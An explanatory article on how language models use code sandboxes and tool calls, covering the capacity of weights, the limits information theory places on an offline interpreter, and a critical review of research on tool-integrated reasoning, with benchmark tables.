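# Language models that write and run code, and the safety limits on how far they may extend themselves

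## Language models, their stored knowledge and the code sandbox

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation of it. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini all run on such models. A model by itself can only produce text. Since 2023, developers have increasingly paired their models with a code sandbox, an isolated environment where ordinary software runs the programs the model writes and returns their output. With a sandbox, a model can work out things it never learned, test an answer before giving it, and save a program for later use. Developers limit how far such a system can extend itself partly by restricting the sandboxes, which often have no internet connection and in many cases delete their files after a while.

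### Weights, tokens and the training cutoff

A model consists mostly of numbers called weights, which are set during training. The largest models have many billions of them. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the model predicts the next word over an enormous body of text, and the training software adjusts the weights slightly after each prediction to make the right word more likely. Anthropic's *Glossary* notes that a model fresh from pretraining is not very good at answering questions or following instructions, so developers fine-tune it, or train it further on additional data. Once training ends, the weights stop changing, and nothing a user types alters them.

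Text goes in and out of the model as tokens, each of which can be a whole word, a piece of a word or a single character. For Claude, a token averages about 3.5 characters of English. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given all the tokens so far. Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *OpaqueToolsBench*, write this as P(x_t | x_<t), where x_t is the next token and x_<t is everything before it. Software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so an answer of a thousand tokens takes a thousand steps. The pick is usually partly random, which is one reason the same question can get different answers.

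The context window is the amount of text that the model can take into account at once. Anthropic compares it to working memory. Context windows are now very large. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists 1 million tokens, or roughly 3.5 million characters, for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. The specification page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input. The model can copy from a document in the window because the exact text is there, but it usually has to reconstruct the contents of a document that appeared only in its training data, using what training stored in its weights.

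Stored knowledge is the information a model can produce from its weights alone, without tools or supplied documents. It ends at the training cutoff, the date when the training text stops. The cutoff is June 2026 for the current Claude models and April 30, 2026 for GPT-6 Astra, so in December 2026 none of them has stored knowledge of that autumn's events. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* warns that a model may not have accurate information about anything after its cutoff.

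Stored knowledge can also be wrong about matters well before the cutoff. The training text contains errors, and a fact that appears in it only once or twice may leave very little trace in the weights. The procedure above produces a likely next token whether or not the weights hold the fact, so the sentence is equally fluent either way. Arithmetic has a similar problem. Hallinan and colleagues list among the basic limits of language models that their knowledge is frozen and that they are often unreliable at tasks as simple as adding numbers. For the strongest models of late 2026, the arithmetic limit probably applies only to long calculations, but those are common.

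### The write-run-read loop

A tool call is model output that a surrounding program executes, returning the result to the model as text and, in some systems, images. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The model produces a request in an agreed format, with the name of a tool and its inputs, and the software that receives the request controls whether anything runs.

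Developers tell the model which tools exist by describing them in the context window. Hallinan and colleagues set this out formally. A tool has four parts: a name n, documentation d, parameters p and an executable function e. The model is given the first three but not e. Given a user's question q and the tool descriptions T, it generates text that may include a call c, consisting of a tool's name and some arguments. The surrounding software computes the result r = e(arguments) and appends it to the context. The model then continues generating text, conditioned on q, T, c and r rather than only q and T. It still works the same way, by predicting the next token, but the text it works from now includes the computed result.

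OpenAI's *Function calling* divides the same exchange into five steps. The application sends the model a request with a list of tools; the model returns a tool call; the application executes it; the application sends a second request that includes the output; and the model returns either a final answer or another call. If it returns another call, the cycle repeats. Anthropic describes this as a programmer's "while" loop. Each reply from the model includes a label for why the model stopped, and as long as the label is "tool use", the software runs the tool and repeats the loop.

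For code execution, the tool is a sandbox and the argument is a program or a command that runs one. The sandbox may be on the customer's machines or on the developer's servers. If it is on the developer's servers, the whole loop normally runs there too, and the customer receives the answer with a log of what ran. In both cases, the model produces only text, which includes the call, the code inside it, and anything it writes after the output comes back. The loop, the sandbox, the time limits and the Python interpreter (the program that executes Python code) are ordinary software, and the same code would run the same way if a person had typed it.

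### The digits of 2^1000

Suppose a user asks for the sum of the decimal digits of 2^1000, the product of a thousand 2s.

1. The surrounding program sends the model the question, together with the description of a tool that runs Python.
2. The model writes a tool call containing one line of code:

```python
print(sum(int(d) for d in str(2**1000)))
```

3. The surrounding program passes the line to the sandbox. There the Python interpreter computes 2^1000 exactly, writes it out as a string of 302 digits, turns each digit back into a number, adds them up and prints 1366.
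4. The surrounding program appends "1366" to the context window and runs the model again.
5. The model writes a sentence giving 1366 as the answer. It makes no further call, so the loop ends.

Doing this in words is much harder. The obvious method, starting from 1 and doubling a thousand times, means writing out roughly 150,000 digits. Repeated squaring is shorter, but the last step from 2^500 to 2^1000 multiplies a 151-digit number by itself, and by the school method that takes 22,801 single-digit products before any adding up. If one product in ten thousand goes wrong, the chance of finishing that step without an error is about one in ten. Guessing takes very little work. 2^1000 has 302 digits, and digits average 4.5, so the sum should be around 1359. That is only seven off, and a reader who couldn't compute the answer would have no reason to doubt it.

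(The question is a well-known programming exercise, so a model may in fact have 1366 in its weights. Change the exponent to some number that nobody has written about and this becomes unlikely, while the program needs only one edit.)

Google's documentation for the Gemini models shows a similar trace, in which the model has to find the sum of the first 50 prime numbers. The model describes a method and writes a short function that tests whether a number is prime. The sandbox prints all 50 primes and their total, 5117, which the model then repeats in its answer. Printing the list is useful because readers can check that it contains 50 numbers.

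Programs can also fail. *Learning How to Use Tools, Not Just When* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that had to calculate 1000! ÷ (800! × 2!), where 1000! means the product of all whole numbers up to 1000. It computed the factorials directly and divided, and Python stopped with an overflow error because its ordinary division produces a type of number with a maximum size. Cancelling 800! by hand first and then multiplying what remained worked. With Anthropic's *Code execution tool*, the model can detect this kind of failure and write a corrected program, because it gets back the program's normal output, its error messages and a return code that is zero only on success. OpenAI's *Code Interpreter* guide describes a model rewriting and rerunning its code until it succeeds, while Google allows up to five such regenerations and 30 seconds of running time. None of these features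 catches a program that runs without errors but computes the wrong thing.

A model also has to learn to use the loop. Xu and colleagues tested a small reasoning model with 1.5 billion weights on MATH500, a set of competition-style mathematics problems. It wrote executable code for 8% of the problems at first, 64% after fine-tuning on worked solutions that contained Python, and 70.5% after a further round of training on a stronger model's preferences between solutions. The share of problems with both code and a correct answer rose from 6% to 63.2%. That gain is less impressive than it looks, because the comparison leaves out problems that the original model solved without code, but it does show that training can instil the habit of using code. Commercial developers do this at a larger scale. Anthropic reports optimizing Claude on thousands of successful runs with its standard tool formats,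 and therefore recommends those formats over custom equivalents.

Developers also use reinforcement learning for such training. The model makes several attempts at a task, each attempt receives a score, and the training software adjusts the weights to make the kinds of output that scored well more likely. The score can come from people who rank the outputs or from a program that checks them, for instance by running the code the model wrote.

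### Search, retrieval and retraining

A model cannot get information about recent events, such as who won an election yesterday, by running code in a sandbox like the one in the example, which held only a Python interpreter and some libraries. It can get that information through web search, which is also a tool call. The surrounding software sends a query to a search engine and returns text that other people have written, so the accuracy of the answer depends on those pages.

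Retrieval works on a chosen collection of documents, such as a company's manuals. Software finds the passages that seem relevant to a question and puts them in the context window with the question. The model need not fetch them itself, as Anthropic points out, though it can if it has a retrieval tool.

Retraining changes a model's weights, so the model can then state new facts with an empty context window and no tools. Running code, searching the web and retrieving documents leave the weights unchanged. A fact obtained in any of these ways is unavailable to the model once it leaves the context window, unless software saves it and supplies it again. Customers mostly cannot retrain the leading models. Anthropic does not currently offer fine-tuning through its programming interface, and OpenAI lists it as unsupported for GPT-6 Astra.

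Companies offer search and code execution as separate tools, but the two often work together. OpenAI lists web search, file search and the code interpreter separately for GPT-6 Astra, and Google lets developers combine its search tool with code execution. When Claude searches the web, the current version of the tool can pass the results through Anthropic's code sandbox, where a program written by the model filters them before they enter the context window. Even then, the sandbox has no internet connection of its own.

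### From research method to standard feature

In 2022, *Program-Aided Language Models* by Luyu Gao and colleagues and *Program of Thoughts Prompting* by Wenhu Chen and colleagues had language models write solutions to mathematics problems as programs and left the calculation to an interpreter. Xu and colleagues credit both papers with early evidence that this substantially improves mathematical performance. In 2023, *Toolformer* by Timo Schick and colleagues introduced a model trained to insert calls to tools such as a calculator and a search engine into its own text. The same year, OpenAI added Code Interpreter to ChatGPT, which brought the write-run-read loop to the general public. The feature is also called Advanced Data Analysis in ChatGPT, as Real Python's *OpenAI Code Interpreter* explains.

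By late 2026 code execution is a routine option. All of Anthropic's current models support tool use, and OpenAI, Google and the Chinese developer Qwen provide hosted sandboxes for their models. Qwen's *Code interpreter* page describes a model that writes and runs Python when a task would benefit from computation. The computers are modest. Anthropic gives Claude one processor, 5 GiB of memory and common libraries for data analysis and mathematics, while OpenAI offers between 1 and 64 GB of memory. Running code is also cheap. Anthropic gives each organization 1,550 free hours a month and then charges five cents an hour, and Google charges only its usual price for tokens.

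A model with a sandbox uses it only for some tasks. According to Anthropic, Claude runs code for calculations with large numbers or many steps, for data analysis and for simulations, but answers simple arithmetic and questions about well-known facts directly. Each call to the sandbox adds at least one round trip between the model and the software, which can take longer than answering a trivial question. Google cautions that switching on code execution sometimes makes a model worse at other tasks, such as writing a story, and that its models differ in how well they use the tool.

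## What the weights can hold and what running code can add

Whether a code sandbox helps with a question depends on where the answer could come from. A stored fact is one the model can state from its weights alone. A derivable fact follows by computation from what the model and its sandbox already contain. An outside fact, such as the result of yesterday's election, cannot be computed from that material.

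A fact can be both stored and derivable. A model almost certainly has 12 × 12 = 144 in its weights, and a program can compute it too. Which labels apply also depends on the model, the sandbox and the date. An election result is an outside fact for a model whose training text ends before the vote, and quite possibly a stored one for its successor.

### Primes, share prices, libraries and files

The smallest prime above 10^100 is 10^100 + 267. A model without that number in its weights can run a program that finds it in well under a second by testing each odd number above 10^100 in turn. The largest known prime depends on what people have done as well as on arithmetic. If someone broke the record after the training cutoff, the new record is an outside fact, which the model can't get from its weights or by calculation.

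Some derivable facts can't be derived in practice. The product of two random 300-digit primes determines both primes, but no published method would recover them on a sandbox's single processor in a reasonable time. A fact is "derivable" if it follows from the material, but whether the model can derive it depends on the time limit and the token budget (the maximum amount of text a model may read and write on a task).

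The current price of a share has to come from outside the model and its code. A program can fit a curve to old prices and print a figure to the cent, but that figure is a forecast. If the user pastes in today's prices, a program can calculate their average or find the day's biggest loser.

If a library in the sandbox is newer than the model's training cutoff, the weights contain either no information about it or information about an older version. The model can still work out how the library behaves by calling its functions or reading its source code. But it needs information from outside the sandbox to know whether the maintainers have released a fix since the sandbox was built.

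An uploaded file works in much the same way. Once a spreadsheet is in the sandbox, the model can compute the total of a column, but it can't tell whether the figures match what the company really sold unless something else in the material contradicts them.

### Bits per parameter

Researchers usually call the weights parameters, and they measure the weights' capacity in bits. One bit can record which of two equally likely answers is correct, so a fact with 1,024 equally likely values takes 10 bits.

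Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on controlled sets of facts in the form (USA, capital, Washington D.C.). They found that the models could store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, even with the weights rounded to 8 bits each. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters can store 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than the English Wikipedia and textbooks combined contain. Models reach this capacity when training presents each fact about 1,000 times, according to the summary *Knowledge Capacity Scaling Laws* (2024), but many real facts appear far less often.

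Morris and colleagues gave a higher estimate in *How much can language models memorize?*, first circulated in 2025. They separated what a model retains about particular training data from what it learns about general patterns. When they eliminated the patterns, so that only memorization could explain a correct prediction, GPT-style models held about 3.6 bits per parameter.

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can store 16 billion bits, or 2 gigabytes. At 3.6 bits, it can store 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. The weights take up 16 gigabytes in the common 16-bit format, so the usable capacity is between an eighth and a quarter of the file size.

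Newer measurements widen the range. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained small two-layer models to memorize random labels and measured 0.785 bits per parameter. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports 2.00 bits per parameter for an adapter, a small set of additional weights that developers train on top of an existing model, in this case Qwen2.5-1.5B. That figure is a lower bound, because the training runs were short and the measure ignored sequences that the adapter had only partly learned. Since these experiments differ in architecture, training time and what counts as stored, 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter is best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

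All of these results come from artificial data. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested real models with 1,400 factual questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Li excluded questions that a rule could answer, such as arithmetic on years, and kept facts like the year a particular institution was founded. Knowing the rough era narrows such a year to about 500 possibilities, but the remaining 9 bits must be stored in the weights. Across 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the score rose with the logarithm of the parameter count, which explained 91% of the variation. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably name the field and one real work of a computer scientist with 10 to 50 citations.

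Language models now need far fewer parameters for the same reasoning skills. By one published estimate, capability per parameter doubles about every 3.5 months. Li calculates that if factual recall had followed the same trend, the score at a given model size would have risen by 0.0129 a month. The measured rise was 0.0013, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The gain in reasoning seems to come from better training, which has done little or nothing for the recall of obscure facts.

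### Memorizing facts or looking them up

*Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models* (Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues, 2025) compares a model that memorizes facts with one that fetches them from a database. The version for the ICLR 2026 conference is titled *Tool use is provably more scalable than in-weight memory*. Each fact consists of a name, an attribute and a value, such as (Thierry de Sienne, birthplace, Germany).

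Their lower bound on the weights comes down to counting. Suppose there are F unrelated facts, each with V possible values. Then there are V^F possible databases. A model with P parameters of b bits each has at most 2^(bP) different settings, and each setting gives one set of answers. A model that could memorize any of the databases therefore needs 2^(bP) ≥ V^F, or

P ≥ F × log₂(V) / b.

Storing a million facts with 1,024 possible values each takes 10 million bits, so a model with 16-bit parameters needs at least 625,000 parameters. At the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, it would need 5 million. Either way, twice as many facts require twice as many parameters.

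A model with a lookup tool avoids this. When asked where Thierry de Sienne was born, it only has to produce a request such as "FIND birthplace FOR Thierry de Sienne" and then put the returned value into a sentence. Houliston and colleagues prove that a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, can do this perfectly with at most eight layers. The first layer records the position of each token. By the third, the model has a flag for every attribute, and only the flag that matches the question's wording is on. The remaining layers write the fixed part of the request for that attribute and copy the name from the question. The number of parameters grows at most with the square of the number of attributes and does not depend on the number of names, because the same copying procedure works for every name.

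The proof needs some assumptions, mostly mild. Each attribute must have its own distinctive wording, and questions and answers must stay below a fixed length. Recall is "unbounded", in the paper's phrase, only in the sense that the size of the weights doesn't limit it. Someone still has to enter every fact into the database, which has to be large enough to hold them all.

The researchers then trained models of different sizes on synthetic databases of people and looked for the smallest that could recall at least 95% of the facts. Without a tool, the required size kept growing with the number of facts, though for small databases it grew more slowly than linearly, which the theory does not explain. With a tool, the required size grew at first and then levelled off at around 1,000 facts. Models trained on fewer facts than that memorized the answers even though they could have looked them up.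 When there were more facts, the models learned the general form of a request, and their accuracy on databases they had never seen jumped.

Real-world facts are usually related, so another experiment made members of the same family more likely to share a birthplace, address and occupation. The stronger the correlation, the fewer parameters the models needed. This fits the counting argument, since correlations rule out many possible databases. Houliston and colleagues take this as a sign that the distinction between facts and rules is not always sharp, and they ask whether a theorem is a fact or a consequence of axioms. In the terms used here, a theorem is derivable, though it may well be stored too.

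The last set of experiments used existing models, from SmolLM2 with 135 million parameters to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The researchers fine-tuned each one on 500 to 50,000 new facts until it could recall at least 95% of them, either from its weights or through the tool. They tracked general ability with HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most plausible of four ways to finish a passage. Memorizing lowered the HellaSwag scores, especially for small models and large sets of facts, and the larger models also declined beyond about 10,000 facts. Learning to use the tool left the scores almost unchanged. It also took fewer than 20 training steps regardless of the number of facts, while memorizing took longer as that number grew.

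Memorization did have an advantage when answering questions, since the model could respond directly, without a tool request or a second pass. Tool training was also slightly unstable, and the researchers had to stop it early to keep the model from losing other abilities.

These experiments are good evidence against using fine-tuning to load a model with facts, at least facts that fit neatly into a database. They are weaker evidence about code sandboxes, because the tool contained every answer in advance. A fresh Python interpreter has no table of birthplaces but can apply rules, and the researchers did not test tools that compute.

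### A table of sums or a calculator

Kang, Jeong and Cho (2025), in *T1*, apply the memorization argument to computation. The task is to check whether a + b = c, where a and b run from 0 to M − 1 and c from 0 to 2M − 2. They prove that if a model learns this task from examples without a tool and makes almost no errors, its weights must contain information about the training examples that grows at least in proportion to M³. This is because there are about 2M³ possible combinations of a, b and c, or just under two billion when M = 1,000. They also prove that a model with a tool that checks sums correctly needs none of this information.

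The second half of the result is nearly true by definition, because it assumes that the model calls the tool correctly and that the tool is right, which leaves nothing to memorize. The weights still have to contain the skill of calling the tool, which takes a fixed amount of capacity that does not depend on the examples.

The first half is too strong as stated. If a training procedure always produced the same weights, and those weights carried out ordinary column addition, the model would make no errors even though its weights contained no information about the training examples. The lemma describes a model that treats every sum as an unrelated fact. Kang and colleagues describe the setting as a simplified, idealized conceptual illustration.

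Models can learn rules. Song and Ye trained small transformers on division in modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around at a fixed prime as hours do on a clock. For the prime 113, they trained on half of the division table, which is 6,328 examples. If the answers were random, memorizing them would take about 43,000 bits, or some 55,000 parameters at 0.785 bits per parameter. The smallest models to reach near-perfect accuracy were slightly below that size. More importantly, they also got right the half of the table they had never seen, so they must have learned something more compact than a table.

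A model that has partly learned a rule may still apply it unreliably. Kang and colleagues had two small Llama models check calculations with three to ten three-digit numbers. Half of the proposed answers were correct, and the rest were off by up to 5%. The 3-billion-parameter model did well at every length, but the 1-billion-parameter model became much less accurate as the calculations got longer. Most of that drop disappeared when the smaller model wrote a Python comparison instead of explaining its reasoning in words. An interpreter applies the rule for addition the same way to three numbers or three thousand, so the model only has to copy the numbers correctly.

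In principle, a large enough model could do this kind of work without the sandbox. Zubić, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this for recurrent models, which carry a fixed amount of internal state from one token to the next. If a tool has a finite number of possible memory states |M| and exchanges a limited set of messages with the model, a recurrent model can replace it by adding about log₂|M| bits of state. For a sandbox with 5 GiB of memory, the size that Anthropic gives Claude, that is about 43 billion bits. Most leading language models are transformers, so the result applies to them only loosely, but it gives a sense of how much working memory even a modest sandbox adds and how impractical it would be to build that much memory into a model.

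### Why an offline interpreter adds no outside facts

An interpreter can make a derivable fact available, but it cannot supply an outside one. Information theory has a precise form of this limit, called the data-processing inequality. Let W be the state of the world, including everything that has happened since the training cutoff. Then

I(W; output) ≤ I(W; weights, prompt, files).

Here I(X; Y) is the mutual information between X and Y, the number of bits by which learning Y reduces uncertainty about X. "Files" covers everything in the sandbox, including the interpreter and its libraries. The inequality holds whenever the world can affect the output only through the weights, the prompt and the files.

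The proof is short. Write Z for the three inputs together and Y for the output. The information that Z and Y jointly carry about W can be split up in two ways:

I(W; Z) + I(W; Y | Z) = I(W; Y) + I(W; Z | Y).

The bar means "given". The second term on the left is zero because, once the inputs are known, the output varies only through randomness independent of W, such as the random choice of tokens. The last term on the right cannot be negative, so I(W; Y) is at most I(W; Z). This bound holds regardless of how long the program runs or how sophisticated it is.

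Suppose that two candidates were equally likely to win yesterday's election, and the only relevant information a model has is a final poll of a type that picks the winner 80% of the time. The result contains 1 bit of information, and the poll provides about 0.28 bits of it. The model can write a program that runs a million simulations, and it might be right about this election, but no method will pick the winner more than 80% of the time on average, or 50% without the poll.

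The earlier example, the sum of the digits of 2^1000, is consistent with this inequality, even though the interpreter produced a number that the model may not have had. The sum is 1366 whatever the state of the world, and mutual information ignores the work needed to reach an answer, so by this measure there was never any uncertainty to remove. The inequality limits what the output can reveal about the world, but it does not limit computing the consequences of information already there, which is what the sandbox is useful for.

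Most practical questions require both facts and computation. If a user uploads 40,000 sales records and asks which product's returns rose fastest, the file contains all the facts needed. Neither the user nor the model can find the answer just by reading the records, but a ten-line program can compute it.

An offline sandbox can still contain facts that the weights lack, and the clearest example is the date on its clock. If the model's training text stopped at some unknown point in the past year, the date provides about 8.5 bits of information (log₂ 365). The model can also combine the date with stored knowledge to work out other things, such as how old somebody is or whether the scheduled day of an election has passed, though not who won.

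Installed software contains facts too. Python includes a table of the world's written characters, and the scientific library SciPy includes measured values of physical constants. Documentation may describe functions added after training ended. A program can also read the processor type and the free memory. The inequality still holds, because all of this is counted in the files on its right-hand side. Apart from the clock and the machine's own condition, this information is only as current as the sandbox's last update. An internet connection would be another, much larger input, so a developer who leaves it out accepts somewhat worse answers to questions about recent events.

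### What has to stay in the weights

If facts take a lot of capacity to store in weights but are easy to look up, one might try to move all of them out. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026) tried something close to this in *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*. They had a language model mark the facts about particular people, places and things in about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia text. This produced a database of 54.6 million entries, such as (Napoleon, Birth Date) → August 15, 1769. They then trained small models on the same text with the lookups written into it. The training software ignored the returned values when it scored the models' predictions, so the models learned to request facts without being directly trained to memorize them.

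The table compares their largest model with an ordinary one of the same size and with the much larger Llama 2. FactScore is the percentage of claims in generated biographies that a trusted source supports. T-REx tests whether a model can complete short factual statements. PopQA consists of questions about obscure subjects.

| Model | Parameters | FactScore | T-REx | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 382 million | 14.0 | 52.0 | 22.7 |
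| Trained with lookups | 382 million | 31.9 | 58.1 | 50.8 |
| Trained with lookups, database off | 382 million | 12.8 | 38.5 | – |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 34.0 | 60.5 | 29.2 |

With the database on, the small model comes close to one 18 times its size on two of the tests and beats it easily on the third. It also does about as well as the ordinary model on general language tests. Deleting an entry from the database removes the fact at once, without the side effects that usually come from trying to train a fact out of a model.

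The third row of the table shows that, without its database, the model does worse than the ordinary model on both tests but still scores well above zero. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some facts got into the weights anyway. They expected that moving very common facts to the database might do harm, since a model can learn those easily. To test this, they ranked the facts by how hard they were for an ordinary model and moved different shares, hardest first. Factual accuracy kept improving as they moved more facts, up to all of them, with no loss in language ability. But this result covers only small models and facts that fit the (entity, relation) → value format. Nobody has shown how to do the same with a general understanding of how economies or diseases work.

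Even a lookup requires some knowledge. To request Napoleon's date of birth, a model needs to recognize that the sentence is about Napoleon, that a date comes next, and that the database field is named "Birth Date". Using a code sandbox requires more knowledge. A model that has never encountered confidence intervals is unlikely to write a program that computes one, even if the right function is already installed.

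Early results suggested that only fairly large models learn to use tools well. In *Toolformer* (2023), models with 124 and 355 million parameters did about as well with tools as without them, and the benefit appeared only at around 775 million. Wikipedia search was an exception, perhaps because it is easy to use. The threshold probably depends as much on the training data as on size. Santillana (2026), in *VectraYX-Nano*, trained a Spanish cybersecurity model with only 42 million parameters, which at first scored zero at choosing tools. Raising the share of tool examples in its fine-tuning data to about one in 21 lifted the score to 0.230 out of 1, and a model with 260 million parameters reached 0.445. Small models can therefore learn to make requests, though these two still made the wrong one more than half the time.

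Some researchers are moving knowledge about tools back into the weights, because descriptions of thousands of tools make the context window long and expensive. In *TInR*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave every tool its own token. They trained a model to produce the token from the tool's documentation and the documentation from the token, and then to use the tools in its reasoning. On tasks from the same collections as its training data, the model produced exactly the right calls 74% of the time, against 63% for the best system that searched the documentation for each task. On a separate benchmark, the figures were 26% and 17%. The approach seems worthwhile for tools that rarely change. If a developer renames a parameter, the description in the weights is out of date until someone retrains the model, whereas a description in the context window takes a minute to edit.

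The model also has to check the results it gets back. The database built by Zhao and colleagues accepts approximate matches, so a request about one person can return the birthday of another with a similar name. A model without information about when either person lived has no basis for detecting the error. The same problem arises with derivable facts when the program is wrong. For example, the sum of the digits of 2^1000 cannot exceed 2,718, because the number has 302 digits and none is larger than 9. If a faulty program prints 4,000, a model that can make that estimate has grounds to look for the mistake.

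## Solving a problem by writing a program

A three-line program can carry out ten million steps, while a model that reasons in words has to write out each one. *ReTool* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists geometry, concise calculation and complex equations among the tasks that reasoning models still struggle to do in text. A short program can often replace pages of this written reasoning.

In *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, Lin and Xu (2025) tried to prove that mixing tool calls into written reasoning gives a model abilities it can't have with text alone. They also measured how many more competition problems a small model solved when it could run Python. Their proofs establish less than they claim, but one useful result still holds.

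### The texts a model can produce

Write q(y|x) for the probability that a model produces the text y in reply to the prompt x. The support of the model is the set of all texts with a probability above zero:

supp(q) = {y : q(y|x) > 0}.

Lin and Xu start from a theorem by Fang Wu and colleagues, who call a model's support (the set of outputs it has some chance of producing) an "invisible leash" on reinforcement learning. If a model has zero probability of producing a particular correct solution, that solution never appears in training, so the training software never rewards it.

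For an actual language model this leash is very loose. The model gives every token in its vocabulary some probability, however small, and multiplying these together gives every finite text a probability above zero. Lin and Xu therefore also use the empirical support, which leaves out texts below a threshold ε:

supp_ε(q) = {y : q(y|x) ≥ ε}.

With ε = 0.001, this set contains the texts that the model would produce at least once in a thousand attempts on average. Few long texts qualify. If a solution has 1,000 tokens and the model gives each token a probability of 0.9, the probability of that exact solution is about 10^−46, even though the model may solve the problem every time, in slightly different words.

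### The random-oracle proof

Lin and Xu's theorem about empirical support states that, for some ε and some family of problems, supp_ε of the text-only model is a strict subset of supp_ε of the model with a tool. Their proof has to show that giving the model a tool removes nothing from this set and adds at least one element.

The argument that a model loses nothing by gaining a tool is that it can choose not to call the tool and still write anything that the text-only model can write.

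For the claim that something is added, they use a random oracle, an imaginary device from cryptography. It answers each new input with a random string of m bits, and gives the same string if it receives that input again. Suppose a problem requires the oracle's output for x. A model with access gets it in one call. A model without access has to guess, and is right with probability 2^−m. For a solution y* that contains the output,

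q_text(y*|x) = p_tool(y*|x) × 2^−m.

If the model with the tool writes y* with probability 1/2 and m is 256, the text-only model writes it with probability about 4 × 10^−78. Any ε between these two probabilities separates the models.

The arithmetic is right, but the oracle is very unlike Python. Its output is independent of the weights, the prompt and the files, so it gives the model outside information, which an offline interpreter cannot do. In a plain-language summary, Lin and Xu (2025) replace the oracle with a cryptographic hash function and write that a text-only model can only guess the result. But a hash function such as SHA-256 is a public algorithm. For a short input, it takes about 600 additions of 32-bit numbers and 1,700 simpler operations on bits. A model that knew the algorithm could write out every step, quite possibly within a million-token context window. It would probably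 make a mistake and get the wrong hash, but it would have all the information it needed. The oracle is a much better description of web search, to which Lin and Xu extend the argument in an appendix.

The argument that a model loses no solutions by gaining a tool is also incomplete. It shows that the model can still produce each text-only solution with a probability above zero, by not calling the tool, but the theorem requires a probability of at least ε. Suppose ε is 1% and the text-only model produces some short solution 1.5% of the time. If the model with the tool calls Python in half of its attempts, it might write the same solution only 0.75% of the time, and the solution would no longer be in the set. The theorem holds if the model with the tool can be any model, since one such model behaves exactly like the text-only model, but this doesn't show that it holds for a model that a developer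 has trained to use tools.

Training a model on solutions with tool calls can make it much worse at reasoning in words. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) describes a model that scored 54.3% without tools on BeyondAIME, a mathematics test. After fine-tuning only on solutions with tool calls, it scored 34.1%. The model still wrote programs when it had no interpreter, made up their output and kept revising its work based on that output. It hit the length limit on 44% of its answers, up from none before fine-tuning. Mixing ordinary written solutions into the training data raised accuracy to 49.0%.

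### Ten million numbers on a token budget

Lin and Xu's other theorem is about cost. They group texts by method, so that two texts count as the same strategy if they solve the problem with the same core algorithm. The cost of a text is the number of tokens in the prompt, the model's output and everything that goes to and from the tool. A strategy [y] is in the feasible support of a model M under a token budget B if at least one text y′ in the group satisfies

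M(y′|x) > 0 and cost(y′) ≤ B.

Their simplest example is a check on every number up to N = 10,000,000:

```python
for i in range(N):
    check(i)
```

The program takes a few dozen tokens, and a larger N adds only a digit or two. To solve the problem in words, the model has to go through the numbers one at a time. At ten tokens each, 10 million numbers take 100 million tokens, about a hundred times what the largest current context windows hold. Lin and Xu write the number of tokens as O(1) for the program, meaning that it stays constant, and as Ω(N) for the solution in words, meaning that it grows at least in proportion to N.

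They give the same contrast for large systems of linear equations, Fibonacci numbers and searches through a network, but the number of tokens stays constant only under certain conditions. A system with 1,000 unknowns can have a million coefficients. If those are in the prompt, they take up at least a million tokens whichever method the model uses. The ten-millionth Fibonacci number has over two million digits, so printing it would exceed the token budget too. Code has a large advantage when the question and the answer are short and the work between them is long, or when the data is in a file that the model doesn't need to read.

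The theorem, as printed, states that there is a problem size n_B such that, for any budget B, the text-only model's feasible support is strictly smaller than that of the model with a tool. The proof again starts with a model that does not use its tool. The next step is to choose a problem so large that working through it in words would exceed B, while the program still fits within B.

In the proof, the size therefore depends on the budget. For every budget, there is a size beyond which only the program fits. For a million tokens and this loop, that size is around 100,000 numbers. The printed statement wrongly puts the size before the budget, but no single size works for every budget. Ten million numbers, for example, are too many for a budget of a million tokens but fit easily into a billion.

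The definition also does not distinguish bad models from good ones, because it requires only a probability above zero. A model with random weights meets that condition for every text, so it has the same feasible support as the best model.

Finally, the theorem compares two ways of writing the same algorithm, but a text-only model may use a different, better algorithm. To count the numbers up to 10,000,000 that are divisible by 7, a program can test each number. A model working in words can instead divide 10,000,000 by 7 and round down to 1,428,571.

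If every method the model knows takes many steps, a program can fit into a token budget that the written-out steps would exceed. This is true of ordinary Python and needs no oracle. Lin and Xu add that a program can also store millions of intermediate values without any of them entering the context window.

### Qwen3-8B with and without Python

Lin and Xu experimented with Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They used reinforcement learning on 10,000 mathematics problems to train it to use Python. They went through the set three times, sampling eight attempts at each problem and limiting each attempt to 16,384 tokens.

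They tested the result on the 2024 and 2025 problems of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME24 and AIME25, 30 problems each) and on 512 of the hardest problems in the Omni-MATH collection. The table gives pass@k, the percentage of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct.

| k | AIME24, Python | AIME24, text | AIME25, Python | AIME25, text | Omni-MATH, Python | Omni-MATH, text |
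|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.3 | 63.3 | 68.4 | 51.8 | 51.3 | 35.9 |
| 8 | 88.3 | 80.5 | 87.9 | 72.6 | 68.7 | 51.5 |
| 64 | 93.1 | 86.5 | 95.0 | 79.8 | 78.0 | 62.7 |
| 256 | 96.7 | 90.0 | 96.7 | 86.7 | 82.0 | 68.4 |

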